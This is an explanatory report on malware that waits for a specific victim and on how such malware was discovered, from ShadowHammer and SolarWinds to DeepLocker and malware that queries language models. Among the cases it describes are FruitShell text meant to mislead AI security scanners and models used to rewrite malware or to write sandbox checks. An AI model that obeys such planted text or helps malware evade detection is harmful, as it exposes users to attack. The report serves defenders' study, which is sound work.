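Between June and November 2018, attackers used the official update service of the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS to distribute a doctored version of its update program. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) reports that over 57,000 Kaspersky users had installed it, and estimates that the total may have exceeded a million. CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, puts the total at about 500,000 computers, of which the attackers seem to have targeted only about 600.

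The program recognized those computers by the addresses of their network cards, which are numbers normally unique to each card. On a targeted computer, it downloaded more malware from the attackers' server, and on other computers it did almost nothing. If 600 of the 500,000 affected computers were targets, a defender would have needed to run the update on copies of about 580 randomly chosen ones for an even chance of seeing it download the malware.

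The file also carried a valid ASUS signature, which normally proves that software comes from its maker and that nobody has altered it. The attackers had signed it with certificates that ASUS had used for at least 3,000 legitimate files, according to Kaspersky's full report of April 2019. A defender who blocked everything signed with those certificates would have blocked those files too.

Some users were suspicious long before any security company was. In June 2018 a Reddit user posted a screenshot of a "critical" ASUS update with no name or version number, and others joined the discussion. Some uploaded a file to VirusTotal and got a clean result. Kaspersky later found that this file was the genuine ASUS updater, so the users had probably uploaded the program that received the update instead of the update itself. When another user raised a similar concern in September, an ASUS representative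 suggested scanning the computer for viruses.

Kaspersky discovered the attack on January 29, 2019, two months after it had ended. Its *ShadowHammer* report credits a new technology in its products for detecting supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already trust. The technology looked for odd fragments of code hidden in legitimate programs, and it flagged the file on a customer's computer. It didn't need to observe the malware attacking anyone, because the attackers had inserted their code into an old ASUS program and the alteration was visible in the file. The researchers then wrote a signature for that sample and used it to find the other 57,000 installations.

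The file also contained the target list, but the attackers had disguised it by replacing each address with a hash, or short fingerprint. Kaspersky found 14 different lists across 230 samples, each with between eight and 307 entries.

Analysts could recover the addresses without reversing the hashes, by hashing every plausible address and looking for matches. A network-card address has 48 bits, which allows about 281 trillion values, but the search can be much narrower because the first half identifies the manufacturer and the assignments are public. Within one manufacturer's block, only about 17 million values remain. Kaspersky recovered all of the more than 600 addresses whose hashes it had found.

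Kaspersky did not publish the MAC addresses at first, but offered a program and a website for people to check whether their computer was on the list. The Australian company Skylight Cyber objected that this "does not really serve" the security community, Tech Monitor reported. Its researchers took the program apart, extracted 619 hashes and recovered 583 of the addresses, according to Cyware's *Researchers publish the list of 583 MAC addresses*. The search took less than an hour on a rented Amazon server with a modified version of Hashcat, The Hacker News (2019) reported. Others cracked the list independently.

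The ASUS list was easier to crack than Gauss because addresses follow a fixed format that a computer can count through, while the names that unlock Gauss could be almost anything. The two searches could also reveal different things. Cracking the ASUS list revealed which network cards the attackers were after and who had manufactured them. It did not directly reveal who owned the cards, although owners could now check whether theirs were listed. It also did not reveal what the attackers wanted from those people, because the second program was never in the update. In November 2018, before anyone had started looking, the attackers shut down the server that supplied that program, and the researchers never obtained a copy.

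### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

The malware used in the SolarWinds attack contained no list of targets. From March 2020, attackers distributed a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer, through updates to Orion, a network-management program made by the American company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The backdoor avoided certain networks and otherwise reported to its operators which network it was on. The operators then chose which victims to pursue, and broke into about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies.

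One of those companies was FireEye, a security firm. In late 2020, its staff investigated an alert that someone had registered a second phone to confirm an employee's logins without the employee's knowledge. The investigation led to stolen security tools and then to the Orion update. FireEye disclosed that the update was compromised on December 13, about nine months after its distribution began. The alert came from the attackers' behavior inside FireEye's network, not from the Orion file. Defenders had no such behavior to notice on the thousands of networks that the attackers had decided to ignore.

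Investigators established that the purpose was espionage, and the US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. They could reach these conclusions because they had access to organizations where the attackers had continued to the next stage. They could not have learned from the Orion file alone which customers mattered to the attackers or what would happen to those customers.

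The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, is a borderline case because it recognized the attacker instead of the victim. Someone who had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer added it to a version released on February 24, 2024. Under the right conditions, it attached itself to the program that handles remote logins. It then waited for a command signed with a secret key that only the attacker held. Analysts could read how the backdoor worked but could not trigger it, because the file contained what was needed to check a signature but not to produce one.

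Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the XZ Utils backdoor by accident. While measuring a database's performance on a test system, he noticed that remote logins used too much processor time and took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and reported the backdoor on a public mailing list on March 29, five weeks after its release. Most Linux users had not yet received the affected versions. Nobody knows whose systems the attacker meant to break into, because the attacker would have sent the commands later, from outside.

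### Keyed malware since Gauss

Keyed payloads continued to appear after Gauss. The MITRE ATT&CK page on environmental keying, as revised in October 2025, lists ten groups and programs as examples, but they vary. One only avoids computers set to certain languages, and another takes its key from whoever starts the program.

Several of the others lock their later stages to a computer that the attackers have already infected. The espionage program InvisiMole, for instance, can encrypt its components so that only that computer can decrypt them. The key makes the files useless to anyone who copies them elsewhere, rather than helping the attacker find a victim as it did in Gauss. An investigator with access to the infected computer may still be able to open the files, but a security company that receives only the files is in much the same position as the researchers who tried to open Gauss.

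Criminals have also keyed malware to broad classes of computers. Arctic Wolf's *GPUGate Malware* describes an attack that the company's security center uncovered on August 19, 2025. Advertisements on Google led people to a fake download page, and the program they downloaded kept its payload encrypted on computers that lacked certain hardware. So many ordinary computers have this hardware that the check does little to select a victim. It probably serves mainly to keep the payload encrypted during analysis, which makes it closer to sandbox evasion than to target recognition.

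The Hacker News' *NetamLoader Malware Targets Government Windows 10 Systems in Asia via .NET Injection* (2026) describes a more narrowly aimed campaign, disclosed in November 2026, that directed malware at a version of Windows 10 made only for government use. Such a case counts as target recognition only if the malware itself checks where it is, because attackers can also reach a narrow group by choosing where to send the malware.

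### Discovery routes and the part of machine learning

The six best-documented programs came to light in quite different ways.

| Discovery route | Case | Unnoticed for | First clue | Purpose recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects, after spreading beyond the target | Stuxnet | At least a year, probably over two | A computer that kept restarting | Yes |
| Resemblance to known malware | Gauss | About nine months | Features shared with Flame | Spying, yes; keyed payload, no |
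| Search of old malware collections | fast16 | About 20 years | An embedded programming language | Largely; victim unconfirmed |
| Automated detector | ShadowHammer | About seven months | Altered code in a signed update | Target list, yes; later malware, no |
| Unrelated alert | SolarWinds | About nine months | An unfamiliar phone on an employee's account | Largely |
| Curious engineer | XZ Utils | About five weeks | Slow remote logins | Mechanism, yes; intended victims, no |

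None of these first clues came from a sandbox in which the malware recognized its target and attacked. Researchers found Gauss and fast16 by looking for features that capable attackers tend to reuse, and the ASUS detector reacted to signs of tampering. These methods all work on a dormant file. The other three discoveries began when something went wrong on a computer or network in ordinary use, and in each case a person had to decide that a small irregularity was worth investigating.

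No public account of the six discoveries shows that machine learning played a part. The closest candidate is the technology that found ShadowHammer, but the public record does not establish whether it used a trained model or human-written rules. With fast16, AI may have helped to explain the file after human researchers had picked it out. A post on the MalwareTips forum, *Fast16 Malware Manipulated Nuclear Weapons Simulation Data to Sabotage Test Results*, attributes Symantec's findings to "AI-assisted reverse engineering", but it is a weak source.

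This absence is weaker evidence against machine learning than it may seem. Stuxnet and Gauss predate most of today's detectors, so those detectors could not have found them first. Companies also seldom explain which component of a product raised an alarm. Fast16 is a better test, because it was on VirusTotal for a long time and nearly all current engines did not flag it, although they had access to the file. But it is one unusual file, built for versions of Windows that hardly anyone still uses.

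### What the record leaves out

Case reports cannot show how common target-recognizing malware is, because they cover only malware that someone has discovered. Six known programs might be most of those that ever existed or a tiny fraction of them. Nor can anyone calculate what share of such malware defenders miss, because the number of undiscovered programs is unknown.

The discovered programs are also unlikely to be typical. Each additional computer that malware reaches gives somebody another chance to notice it. Suppose that every infected computer independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of leading to a discovery. The chance that malware on $n$ computers comes to light is then

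$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^n$$

If each infected computer independently had a one-in-100,000 chance of leading to the malware's discovery, malware on 500,000 computers, roughly the lower estimate for the ASUS update, would have an over 99% chance of being found. Malware on ten computers would have a one-in-10,000 chance. Known cases therefore overrepresent attacks that passed through many bystanders' computers, such as Stuxnet, ShadowHammer and SolarWinds. The one-in-100,000 figure is invented, and real chances vary between computers, but the direction of this bias doesn't depend on it. An attacker who delivers one file to one victim avoids most of these chances of discovery, so such attacks are less likely to appear in the record.

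The times to discovery are biased too. They come only from programs that somebody eventually found, so they leave out the best-hidden ones, which would raise the average. Before April 2026, the longest known time to discovery was far shorter than fast16's 20 years. SentinelOne suspects that other important samples are still in collections, labeled as old but interesting, because nobody has the context to recognize them.

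Published cases also tend to omit defenders' successes, which makes defenders look worse than they are. When an antivirus product blocks a target-recognizing program as it arrives, it records one more malicious file among thousands, and usually nobody investigates what target would have triggered the program. The published cases are therefore weak evidence of whether machine-learning detectors have stopped many of these programs or almost none.

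Finally, investigators choose what to publish. Security companies have a commercial interest in publicizing discoveries that make their products look good, and victims often prefer not to disclose attacks. MITRE ATT&CK relies on published reports, so its ten examples of environmental keying include only reported cases. They do not include Gauss, the best-known keyed payload. To estimate how often detectors miss dormant malware, researchers need a collection of known malicious programs, including some that the detectors under test did not help to find.

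## Malware that contains or calls an AI model

An AI model can help malware recognize its victim, or it can supply instructions once the malware is running. IBM researchers demonstrated AI-based target recognition in 2018. Since 2025, security companies have found malware that contacts a language model for instructions, but the model did not pick out the intended victim in any of the main cases they have described.

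### The DeepLocker demonstration

In August 2018, IBM researchers presented DeepLocker at the Black Hat security conference. They had hidden the WannaCry ransomware in a video-conferencing application. SecurityWeek's *IBM Researchers Describe “DeepLocker” as a Stealthy, Evasive, Targeted Attack Methodology* explains that a neural network in the application looked for the intended victim's face in the webcam picture. The program could derive the key to decrypt the ransomware when that person sat in front of the computer, and otherwise worked only as a conferencing application.

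IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018), the summary of the talk, lists sounds, locations and features of the computer as possible triggers besides a face. Marc Stoecklin of IBM told SecurityWeek that a neural network could recognize a journalist's computer by the writing style of the documents on it.

According to the summary, the disguised ransomware escaped detection by antivirus engines and sandboxes. But the summary doesn't include product names, detection rates, or how often the neural network missed the right face or accepted a wrong one. It also doesn't describe a comparison with the same ransomware under ordinary encryption, which would matter because a keyed payload without any AI can also escape both antivirus engines and sandboxes. The demonstration showed that the design worked, but not how much the network helped hide the ransomware. Nobody seems to have published an independent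 detection trial in the eight years since.

eWEEK's *IBM Demonstrates DeepLocker AI Malware at Black Hat* reports that defenders could not catch DeepLocker by watching for connections to an attacker's server, because the malware carried everything it needed. IBM instead suggested monitoring applications for departures from their normal behavior. A conferencing program that starts encrypting documents would be an obvious example, but by then the ransomware would have reached its victim. IBM was also researching deception, in which defenders feed malware false information to misdirect or disable it. To expose DeepLocker this way, a defender would have to know whose face to show it. Stoecklin also wanted detectors to rely less on fixed rules and more on AI. Neither article reports a test of any of these defenses.

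Ilia Kolochenko, who ran the security company High-Tech Bridge, told SecurityWeek that existing defenses could reliably handle such new attack methods and that he saw no reason for panic. He offered no measurements either. At the time, IBM had not seen any attacker use anything like DeepLocker.

### What a neural trigger changes

DeepLocker encrypts its payload and uses a neural network only to supply the key, so the theoretical limit on detecting keyed payloads applies to it unchanged. *The First Step Towards Modeling Unbreakable Malware* (2020) argues that even the program's complete source code would not help a defender recover the payload, because the code does not contain the key and nobody could try every possible target. The same is true of Gauss, which used no AI.

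A neural network gives the attacker a wider choice of targets. An ordinary keyed payload needs exactly the same value each time, so one different letter in a folder name would produce a useless key. A face never looks exactly the same to a camera twice, but a network can turn many different pictures of one person into the same output. An attacker can therefore key malware to a person instead of a computer.

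Analysts also learn less about the target from a neural trigger. Gauss's analysts at least knew that its key depended on installed software. *AI-Powered GUI Attack and Its Defensive Methods* (2020) points out that a neural network is so complex that analysts who found the malware would still struggle to determine who or what it was searching for. They could see that the program passed camera pictures to a network, but might not be able to tell whether the network was meant to recognize a face, a room or an object.

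But the network's tolerance for varied pictures of the victim can also help the defender, because the network will sometimes accept a picture of somebody else. Suppose it wrongly accepts one person in 100,000. A defender who ran photographs of about 69,000 randomly chosen people through the network would then have an even chance of unlocking the payload. If a million people installed the application, the same error rate would also unlock the payload for about ten bystanders. A stricter network would make both outcomes less likely, but it would also be more likely to miss the victim.

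The one-in-100,000 figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real rate for a trigger like this. A defender with a good guess about the target might need far fewer attempts. For example, a company that suspected an attack on its executives could start with their photographs. Photographs alone would fail if the malware also required other features, and Stoecklin told SecurityWeek that a handful of details could single out anyone in the world.

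Defenders can't treat a neural network by itself as a warning sign. Dhilung Kirat, another of the IBM researchers, told eWEEK that many applications already contained machine-learning models, so DeepLocker could sit beside code a company would expect to find. A conferencing program also has a good reason to use the camera. Flagging every program that contains a neural network and uses the camera would produce a flood of false alarms, as would flagging every program that hides encrypted code.

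### Google's five malware families

Most of the AI-using malware that companies have found since then works differently from DeepLocker. It typically sends a request to a large language model and acts on the reply, rather than carrying a small neural network that recognizes something. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes five malware families with new AI features.

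| Malware | Part played by AI | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FruitShell | Contains text meant to mislead AI security tools | Seen in operations |
| PromptFlux | A model rewrites the program to avoid antivirus detection | Experimental |
| PromptLock | A model writes scripts that search for, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |
| PromptSteal | A model writes commands that collect documents and system details | Seen in operations |
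| QuietVault | AI tools already on the victim's computer search it for more secrets | Seen in operations |

Google does not describe a model recognizing an intended victim in any of the five malware families. PromptSteal comes closest to a targeted attack, because APT28, a group working for the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. Google called this its first observation of malware querying a language model in a live operation. But APT28 itself chose the country to attack, and the model turned fixed requests into commands, which the malware ran without checking.

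The two experimental programs, PromptFlux and PromptLock, were further from practical use. PromptFlux was meant to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code repeatedly so that signatures would no longer match it. Its author had disabled the function that replaced the old code with the new, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a computer or a network. Google identified PromptLock as a proof of concept.

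PromptSteal still poses a new difficulty for static analysis, because the commands that steal the documents are not in the file. But it reveals more about those missing commands than ShadowHammer did about its missing second program, because the file has to contain the request to the model in ordinary English. An analyst can read that request and learn what the attacker wanted, even without the model's reply.

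Google's report does not show how common such malware is. Google based it on what it calls the "broader threat landscape" and did not say how many files it had examined. Google also runs Gemini, so it can observe malware that misuses Gemini better than malware that depends on another company's model. A February update, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), found that attackers used AI more in the last quarter of 2025. It lists gains in researching victims, deceiving people and developing malware, all of which an attacker does before the malware runs.

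### Unit 42's search of customers' computers

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much AI-linked malware reaches ordinary computers. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 files from its own sandbox reports, VirusTotal and published research, then looked for them in records from its customers' computers and firewalls. The criteria were deliberately broad, so the files included programs that used a language model to carry out an attack as well as ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in the file name.

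Only 12 of the 405 files (3%) had appeared on customers' computers. Many of the others were demonstrations of a technique, with features a real criminal would have removed, such as ransom addresses from which nobody could collect the money. Companies had uploaded others to test their defenses. The rest used the name of an AI product to attract victims but contained no significant AI.

The 12 files came from five families. Eight were versions of FunkSec, ransomware whose developer probably wrote part of it with a language model. The most widespread was a fake recipe application, which reached more than 50 organizations. Its valid signature at first kept static detection from flagging it. Behavioral monitoring then marked it as suspicious because almost no other program in those organizations came from the same signer and its contents looked encrypted or compressed, and a sandbox run confirmed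 that it was malicious.

Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 programs as calling a model while running. AI had helped write some of them and advertise others. Unit 42 also found no signs of targeting, since the infections were spread across three countries and several industries without concentrating in any of them. It concluded that attackers were putting AI into widely distributed tools rather than reserving it for particular victims.

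Unit 42 says its company's products detected and blocked every one of these programs that tried to reach a customer. It also says existing methods are sufficient because AI changes how people write malware, not how it runs. The evidence for this is thin. Somebody had already identified the files as malicious or suspicious before Unit 42 searched for them, so the count could not include a program that every security tool had missed. The sample was also small, and eight of the 12 files were close relatives. Even if all 12 had been unrelated, a product that stops only 78% of such files would have had about a 5% chance of stopping them all.

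The records are also old. Those from customers' computers end in June 2025, the month Google identified PromptFlux and PromptSteal and 14 months before Unit 42 published the study. The 3% figure therefore covers a period when malware that queries a language model had barely appeared.

### CAIRN and ClosedQuorum

In September 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, released CAIRN, a toolkit for finding malware that uses or exploits AI. CAIRN searches descriptions of files without downloading or running the files (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). It has up to 24 filters that look for traces of AI use, such as requests written for a model, the internet addresses of model providers, and text addressed to AI scanners.

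A single trace is weak evidence, because harmless programs that use AI contain many of the same addresses. CAIRN therefore sorts files into three categories: those that merely contain a trace, those with a combination of traces that suggests the malware uses AI, and confirmed members of known malware families.

The first discovery Talos published from this work was ClosedQuorum, a Windows program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Malware that takes instructions usually gets them from a server the attacker controls. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that ClosedQuorum instead queries up to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) and carries out the action that receives the most votes. According to *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026), the models choose only from a fixed list of actions, such as stealing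 data or making sure the malware survives a restart.

The models therefore determine the order of steps in an attack that has already begun, but not whom to attack. The program has little need to recognize a particular victim, because almost anyone's passwords and wallets are worth stealing.

Talos linked ClosedQuorum's developer to posts on criminal forums about payment-card fraud, but could not confirm that anyone had deployed the malware. The version in public circulation had dummy access keys, so the researchers worked out the voting process from the code and never saw it run from beginning to end. Five weeks later, Raghuprasad (2026) reported in *NIK C2* that Talos had found another AI-equipped system for controlling malware, this one in actual use.

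Other evidence also suggests that this development is at an early stage. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, a commentary on its 2026 report on attacks it had investigated, one of the team's directors said that campaigns with malware that calls a model for instructions had not yet had major effects, but he expected this to change as more attackers adopt the method. A colleague described ransomware in which an AI agent managed several stages of an extortion from start to finish, with some human help.

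### A model that decided whether to attack

One program used a language model to decide whether to attack. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarizes a Unit 42 investigation of two samples. The first was this program, a dropper, which is malware that installs other malware. Before installing anything, it sent information about the computer to a language model to assess whether it was safe to proceed. The second sample stole data. It also contained calls to a model, but the calls did nothing useful, and Unit 42 described them as "AI theater".

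The dropper's question was about safety, so this was sandbox evasion, not target recognition. The two would look alike to a defender, though, because in both cases the malware does nothing until it receives a favorable answer. Like a plain trigger check, the dropper was easier to deal with than DeepLocker. An analyst could read its question in the file, and a defender who controls a sandbox's internet connection could probably intercept the question, supply a favorable answer and watch what happened next.

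Language models have also become better at writing such checks. *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered*, by the security company Netskope, reports a test in which GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 could not write reliable code for recognizing virtual machines, the simulated computers on which most sandboxes run. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 did much better, and its safety restrictions became the main obstacle. Even GPT-5 is no longer a recent model, so defenders can take little reassurance from the unreliability of older ones.

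### How far to trust the companies' findings

Google, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco all sell security products, and IBM presented DeepLocker while developing AI-based defenses. Such companies can gain from announcing a frightening new threat, and also from announcing that their products already stop it. Google wrote of a "new operational phase of AI abuse", while Unit 42 found that most AI-linked malware had never left research collections. These statements are compatible because Google was describing new techniques, a few of which attackers had used, and Unit 42 was counting files on its customers' computers during an earlier period.

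File counts are a poor guide to the number of attacks. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* reports more than 1,000 malicious files on VirusTotal that connect to language models, well over twice as many as Unit 42 collected. But Unit 42 found that researchers and testers had submitted many of its files, sometimes uploading the same one repeatedly, and much of Rubrik's total may have a similar origin.

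All of these collections are also limited to what the companies' tools can recognize. CAIRN's filters are suited to programs that mention a model provider or contain a request to a language model. DeepLocker did neither, and a small image-recognition network inside an ordinary application might well escape the filters. Malware made for one victim is also unlikely to have reached a customer of any given company. The lack of reported cases from these companies is therefore weak evidence against AI-based target recognition. There is stronger evidence that attackers have mainly used AI for other purposes, because several companies with different tools and customers found the same thing.

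### Detectors against AI-written malware

Language models can also help an attacker write malware that contains no AI. *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Botacin, who found that GPT-3 could alter existing malware but could not write a working program from a general description. Models have improved a great deal since then. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) compared AI-written scripts with real malicious ones and found that the text often differed considerably while the harmful behavior stayed the same.

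That result suggests that AI-written malware should be harder to catch by comparing its text with known samples than by observing what it does. Experiments with detectors partly support this. *LLMalMorph* (2025) tested 618 variants a language model had produced from ten Windows programs. For several of the more complex programs, detection by antivirus engines typically fell by 10–15%. A machine-learning detector did much worse. Up to 91% of attempts to evade it succeeded, although nobody had designed the variants to defeat that kind of detector. Commercial antivirus products combine several methods, which may be why their detection fell less. The experiment used only ten original programs and one machine-learning detector, so it cannot show how large the difference would be in general.

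Retraining a detector on AI-written variants recovers some of the accuracy it loses on AI-rewritten malware. In *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring*, Tran, Dahle and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that examine a map of which parts of an Android program call which others. The classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 60% in some cases when a language model had rewritten the malware. They then had a language model rewrite parts of the programs in the training data and trained the classifiers on the results as well. This improved accuracy on rewritten malware by up to 10% compared with simpler ways of varying the training data.

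The classifiers' task was to name a malicious program's family, so the drop looks more serious than it would be for many defenders. A detector that gets the family wrong may still recognize the program as malware and block it.

Tran and colleagues' other test suggests that these classifiers lose much of their accuracy on malware that differs from their training data, whether a person or a language model produced the difference. Without special training, four types of classifier scored between 92% and 95% on familiar malware but only 55% to 59% on unfamiliar real malware. Training on functions that a language model had rewritten raised one classifier's score on the unfamiliar malware from 57.8% to 61.0%, a gain no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

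Defenders can't rely on signs of AI authorship instead. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security says that AI-written scripts often have unusually tidy comments, sometimes with emojis. Compiling the code removes the comments, and disguising the program removes other clues. Harmless software also increasingly has the same style because its programmers use the same models. AI authorship also doesn't prove that a malicious program works, since Arctic Wolf found samples in its own collection of AI-written malware that could not run because the model had made mistakes.

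None of these experiments tested malware that stays dormant until it finds its target. Retraining can enable a static detector to recognize rewritten code, which should help against a plain trigger check but not against a keyed payload.

AI may make target-recognizing malware harder to find by helping attackers produce a different file for each victim, which makes signatures and blocklists less useful. FunkSec's developer produced at least seven versions in six days, and Unit 42 thought this pace suggested help from a language model. Those versions still shared most of their code and Unit 42's products caught them all, so quick production alone did not make them hard to recognize.

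### How an outside model can expose malware

DeepLocker carried its own neural network and did not need to contact any outside system. Malware that calls a commercial language model depends on a company the attacker does not control, which gives defenders several more chances to detect it.

Malware that calls an AI model has some of the evidence in its file. It needs a request to send and usually an access key that identifies an account with the model's provider. Rubrik Zero Labs observed malware authors writing these keys directly into their programs. An analyst who finds a key can report it, and the provider can close the account, which cuts off the malware's access to the model on every infected computer at once, including those that no defender has examined. An antivirus update protects only the computers that receive it. Google disabled the accounts and other resources connected with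 PromptFlux, whose file contained such a key.

The provider may also notice the misuse first. Neely (2026), in *When command and control moves into model APIs*, notes that requests may leave records on the provider's systems, and that a refusal or a request limit can interrupt the attack. He adds that this does not establish what each provider can see, or whether any had noticed ClosedQuorum. A provider would also have to distinguish an attacker's requests from those of security researchers, who ask about many of the same things.

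Attackers have already exposed their operations to an AI provider while developing malware. According to Google's 2025 report, the Iranian state group TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the campaign.

Using an outside AI model to recognize a target would be especially revealing. The malware would have to send the model's provider a description of each computer it reached, along with some indication of its target. The provider could then have records even from bystanders' computers, where the malware otherwise did nothing. A keyed payload reveals far less because it checks for its target on the computer itself.

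A connection to a model provider is a weaker clue on the defender's own network, because ordinary applications make such connections all day. It is more informative when the program making it has no obvious use for a language model. Neely therefore advises organizations to keep watching what unfamiliar programs do on their computers rather than leave detection to the providers.

Attackers can also reduce their dependence on any one provider. ClosedQuorum can continue if one of its four AI services stops responding, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), so several companies might have to block it before it loses all of its models. PromptSteal probably used stolen access keys, and tracing them would lead investigators to another victim instead of the attacker. QuietVault relied on AI tools that the victim had installed,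 so a provider could easily mistake its requests for the victim's own.

Rubrik Zero Labs expected some attackers to start connecting to the model through their own servers, and thought that states could run their own models. A commercial provider would then see little or nothing of the infected computers. But the malware would again have to contact the attacker's server, and defenders have long experience finding and blocking such servers.

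## What sandbox studies have measured

Most research on malware in sandboxes concerns programs that evade sandboxes, and the large studies do not separately count programs that wait for a particular victim. These studies are still useful because defenders use many of the same methods to try to activate both kinds.

### How common sandbox evasion is

For *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021), Maffia, Nisi and colleagues ran 183,340 Windows programs in a sandbox that could recognize 53 known techniques for detecting or obstructing analysis. The sandbox sometimes gave false information to programs that examined their surroundings, because a program that detected the sandbox might have stopped there, and the researchers would have missed any later checks.

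Researchers collected 20,000 malicious programs from each year between 2016 and 2020. Among the programs that started, the share using at least one evasive technique was 32% for 2016, 30% for 2018 and 40% for 2020. In *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware*, Galloro, Polino and colleagues (2022) also found a slight increase of 12% over ten years, but the techniques themselves changed much more.

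Maffia and colleagues found at least one evasive technique in 8.4% of the harmless programs that started, so evasion is a weak warning sign. If 1% of the files a defender examines are malicious, and 40% of those are evasive, only about one in 22 of the programs that use such a technique would be malware. The true proportion could be even lower, because the harmless collection was mainly free and open-source software, and commercial programs such as games more often resist analysis to prevent piracy.

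Knowing a file's family is also not enough to tell whether the file is evasive. Of 697 malware families in a separate collection, 472 had at least one evasive sample, but only 33 were evasive in every sample.

### Why the estimates differ

Earlier estimates disagreed widely. The table shows several that Maffia and colleagues reviewed, followed by their own figure for malware from 2020.

| Published | What counted as evasion | Share of malware |
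|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Less malicious behavior under observation | 40% |
| 2009 | Techniques made for one particular sandbox | 0.03% |
| 2011 | Attempts to evade that same sandbox | 26% |
| 2012 | Techniques for recognizing virtual machines | 81% |
| 2017 | Techniques against one type of analysis tool | 16% |
| 2021 | Any of several dozen known techniques | 40% |

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. The 2009 and 2011 figures concern the same sandbox, but the 2009 figure includes only techniques made specifically for it. About 12% of the samples in the 2009 study also stopped without doing much, which may or may not have been evasion.

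Evasion is also hard to measure because a program can have innocent reasons for examining its surroundings. Maffia and colleagues ran 10,000 samples twice, changing what each program could learn from one check. In about 92% of cases involving the four most common checks, the program behaved the same way both times, so it was probably not using the check to hide. The researchers left these four checks out of their count. One of them appeared in more than 55% of the samples in every collection, including the collection of harmless software, so counting it would have classified most of the harmless samples as evasive.

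Estimates also depend on how researchers look for checks. A search of a file's code finds checks that may never run, while a sandbox misses checks in code the program never reaches. The sandbox that Maffia and colleagues used detected only published techniques, so it would not have counted a check for one specific victim unless the check used one of those techniques.

Maffia and colleagues included a program in their yearly collections only if at least ten antivirus products had flagged it. This kept out harmless files, but it also excluded malware that few products recognized, and a program made for one victim is likely to be in that group.

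### Whether targeted malware is more evasive

A comparison published in 2016 did not find that malware from well-funded, targeted attacks resists analysis more than ordinary malware does. The researchers searched 1,037 samples from publicly reported targeted attacks and 16,246 samples from six common malware families for anti-analysis techniques, without running the files.

About 69% of the targeted samples contained techniques for detecting a debugger, a tool for pausing and inspecting a running program. That was a smaller share than in most of the common families. About 84% contained techniques for detecting virtual machines, a larger share than in any common family. But for each kind of technique, some common families used more per sample, so the researchers concluded that targeted malware does not necessarily use more of these techniques than common malware. Antivirus products nevertheless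 recognized the targeted samples least often.

Maffia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by running the malware. Of the samples from documented targeted campaigns, 29.6% used at least one evasion technique, a slightly smaller share than among ordinary malware in any of the five years. The 84% figure came from searching code for a different list of techniques, so the drop to about 30% doesn't show that targeted malware became less evasive.

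Targeted malware may still be hard to activate despite these results. A program that acts only on its victim's computer will usually stay dormant in a sandbox, whether or not it recognizes the sandbox. Attackers may also have a reason to let their malware run on virtual machines, since many organizations now use them for ordinary work. Both collections came from public reports, so they contain only targeted malware that somebody had found.

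### How much one program varies between computers

Sandbox studies don't show how programs behave on ordinary users' computers. In *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues examined 7.6 million traces of running programs that an antivirus company had recorded on 5.4 million computers in 2018. The programs had passed the company's static detection, and nobody yet knew whether they were malicious. A year later the researchers could label 2,424 of them as malware, 1,621 as potentially unwanted programs, such as intrusive adware, and 22,443 as harmless.

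When each program's runs were sorted by number of actions, the middle half spanned 59 actions for the median malicious program and eight for the median harmless one. An average run contained about 150 actions, so an analyst who saw only one run could get quite a misleading picture of the malware.

Some of this variation was unintentional. The Ramnit worm, for instance, took many extra steps on computers where it had to exploit a Windows flaw to gain more control, but skipped them if it already had that control or the flaw was absent.

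A measure based on the middle half of the runs misses rare behavior. A program that attacked on one computer in 100 and did the same harmless things on the rest would have a spread of zero. The researchers also compared nearly the whole range of runs, from the 1st to the 99th percentile. This made malware harder to distinguish from other software. Some harmless programs also behave very differently on a few computers, so an unusual burst of activity is not enough to show that a trigger has fired.

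Avllazagaj and colleagues then asked how many computers an analyst needs. They took distinctive pieces of the names of files that a malicious program created on one computer and looked for them in its other runs. On average, these pieces appeared in 82% of the other runs. With names from three computers, the figure rose to about 90%, and further computers added little. For other kinds of evidence, an analyst needed up to seven computers. Rerunning the program on the same computer weeks later was less informative than running it on a different one.

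The study's recommendation is good advice for ordinary malware and a warning about detectors trained on sandbox traces, but it does not apply to malware with a narrow target. The study included only programs that had appeared on at least ten computers, and its recommendation concerns behavior common among them. If malware acts on one computer in 1,000, the chance of seeing it act on any of seven randomly chosen computers is only 0.7%.

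### Making the sandbox more realistic

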